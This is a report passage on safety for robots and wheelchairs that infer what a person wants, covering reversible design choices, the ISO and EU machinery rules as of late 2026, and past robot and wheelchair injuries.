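The earlier threshold rule makes a helper more cautious about irreversible actions, but only if the helper's probabilities are right. A designer can reduce this dependence on accurate probabilities by giving the helper a reversible way to do the job.

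Suppose a robot is clearing a kitchen worktop and finds a pan of sauce. It can move the pan aside, which gains the person 8 if she has finished with it and loses her 5 if she hasn't, because she has to move it back. Or it can pour the sauce away and wash the pan, which gains 10 or loses 100. Washing is better only if the probability that she has finished is above about 98%. At 99%, washing is worth 8.9 on average and moving the pan 7.87, so a rule against pouring things away loses her only about 1. If the robot calculates 99% when the true probability is 90%, the rule saves her a great deal. Washing is then worth −1 and moving the pan 6.7. (These numbers are invented.)

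Whether an action is reversible depends on who has to reverse it and how soon they do. A robot can easily take a cup back down from a high shelf, but a wheelchair user may not be able to reach it. Anyone can switch an oven back on, but a cake that has already sunk won't rise again. A helper should therefore check that the person can undo the action herself before its effects become permanent.

Reversible mistakes can still add up. In Patel and Chernova's simulated homes, the robots only moved objects that the person could move back, but the worst robot more than doubled that person's work.

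### The rules in late 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate safety standards for industrial robots, service robots and wheelchairs. A standard isn't a law, but following one is often the simplest way to show that a product meets the law.

| Rules | What they cover | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Revised in 2025 |
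| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including personal care robots | 2014 edition, with a revision in its final stages by June |
| ISO 7176 | Wheelchairs | A series of separate parts |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

ISO 10218 covers the factory safeguards. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists speed limits, separation distances and protective stops among its topics, and IBF Solutions reports that it now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066. But part 2 excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, household products and machines that transport people (ISO, 2025). It also excludes the hazards of driving when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so a warehouse robot that drives to a shelf and picks an item needs other rules for the driving. Part 1, which covers the robots themselves, has similar exclusions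 (ISO, 2025).

ISO 13482 is the standard that best fits a household helper. According to its ISO page, the revision is a final draft that will replace the 2014 edition and doesn't cover industrial or medical uses. The 2014 edition includes robots that carry people, but an earlier draft of the revision (ISO, 2024) set no requirements for carrying people or for taking part in road traffic. If the final text also omits these requirements, a self-driving wheelchair will fall outside both robot standards.

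The ISO 7176 series covers a wheelchair's stability, brakes, top speed, ability to climb obstacles, and power and control systems. These tests show whether the chair stops when the user lets go of the joystick, but they aren't designed to show whether it turns towards the door the user wants.

Whether medical-device law applies to a product depends on what the manufacturer says it is for. In the United States, a powered wheelchair intended for medical purposes is generally a class II device, and the manufacturer usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. In the European Union, it is generally class I, the lowest risk class, and the manufacturer can declare on its own that the chair meets the rules. Medical devices that are also machines must meet EU machinery requirements where these are more specific than the medical-device rules. A company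 that calls its product an everyday vehicle, as Strutt does with the ev1, may avoid medical-device law, but in the EU it would still have to consider the machinery rules.

The older Machinery Directive remains the main EU law for machines until 20 January 2027. The new regulation requires driverless mobile machines to work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. Machines that learn and act with some autonomy must, where relevant, respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and communicate what they will do and why. This is the closest the regulation comes to addressing how machines infer a person's intent. It sets no limit on how often a machine may misunderstand someone, and neither do the published scopes of the ISO standards.

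A useful test could measure how far a wrong guess moves the person before she can correct it, as well as how often the guess is right. At 5 km/h, a user who takes one second to notice and push back has travelled 1.4 metres.

A second change comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, which takes machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes this as reorganizing the duties rather than removing them, but says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

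Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that workers have no equivalent protection in the meantime, because the Machinery Regulation contains no comparable AI-specific duties. The regulation does lack such duties on matters such as the quality of training data, but it has some rules for learning machines, including the ban on unsafe changes to their own settings and a separate assessment procedure for safety components that keep learning.

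It isn't clear whether goal-inference software would count as a safety component. The introduction to the 2026 regulation says that AI intended solely for "user assistance" has no safety function. But the legal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A program that steers a wheelchair towards the wrong side of a road could meet that definition if a wrong guess counts as a failure even when the software is otherwise working normally.

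### What has injured people so far

In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. It was part of an automated system that stored and fetched parts from tall racks, much as warehouse robots do now. When the system didn't supply parts properly, Williams climbed into the racks to get them, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind. The vehicle kept running while he was in its path, and nothing warned him that it was coming. The system didn't try to infer what he wanted, so he died because protection was missing, not because of a wrong inference.

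In November 2023 a robot arm killed a technician at a vegetable packing centre in South Korea. The arm lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, and he was checking its sensor before a test run. According to news reports, it failed to distinguish him from a box, grabbed him and pressed him against the conveyor belt. The error was in detecting a person, not in inferring his goal. Cutting the power before he came within reach would have protected him whatever the sensor detected. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to have switches that isolate them from their energy supply and that workers can lock in the off position.

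Warehouse robots can also injure people without touching them. In 2020 the investigative outlet Reveal reported that serious injuries at Amazon's US warehouses were about 50% more common at those with robots, and linked this to faster quotas for the workers. Amazon disputed the conclusions. A protective stop can't prevent back strain from working too fast, though the Machinery Regulation does call for designs that avoid a work rate set by the machine.

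Wheelchair injuries are far more common than deaths from robots. US emergency departments treated more than 100,000 injuries involving manual or powered wheelchairs in 2003, most of them caused by tipping or falling. Almost none of those chairs could infer a destination, so the figure provides no evidence about shared control.

None of these cases resulted from a wrong inference about what someone wanted, and no well-documented injury from a warehouse robot or powered wheelchair appears to have either. Even in the hypothetical forklift near miss that Social Europe uses to argue for stricter AI rules, the system fails to detect a person, and the driver brakes in time.

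This may mainly reflect how few machines that infer goals are in everyday use. Such an injury could also be hard to identify. If a chair steered towards the wrong door and hit the frame, the accident report would probably describe a collision. An investigator would need a record of the user's command, the chair's estimate of the user's goal and the movement it chose. The Machinery Regulation will require learning machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but a manufacturer that classes goal inference as user assistance might not record it.
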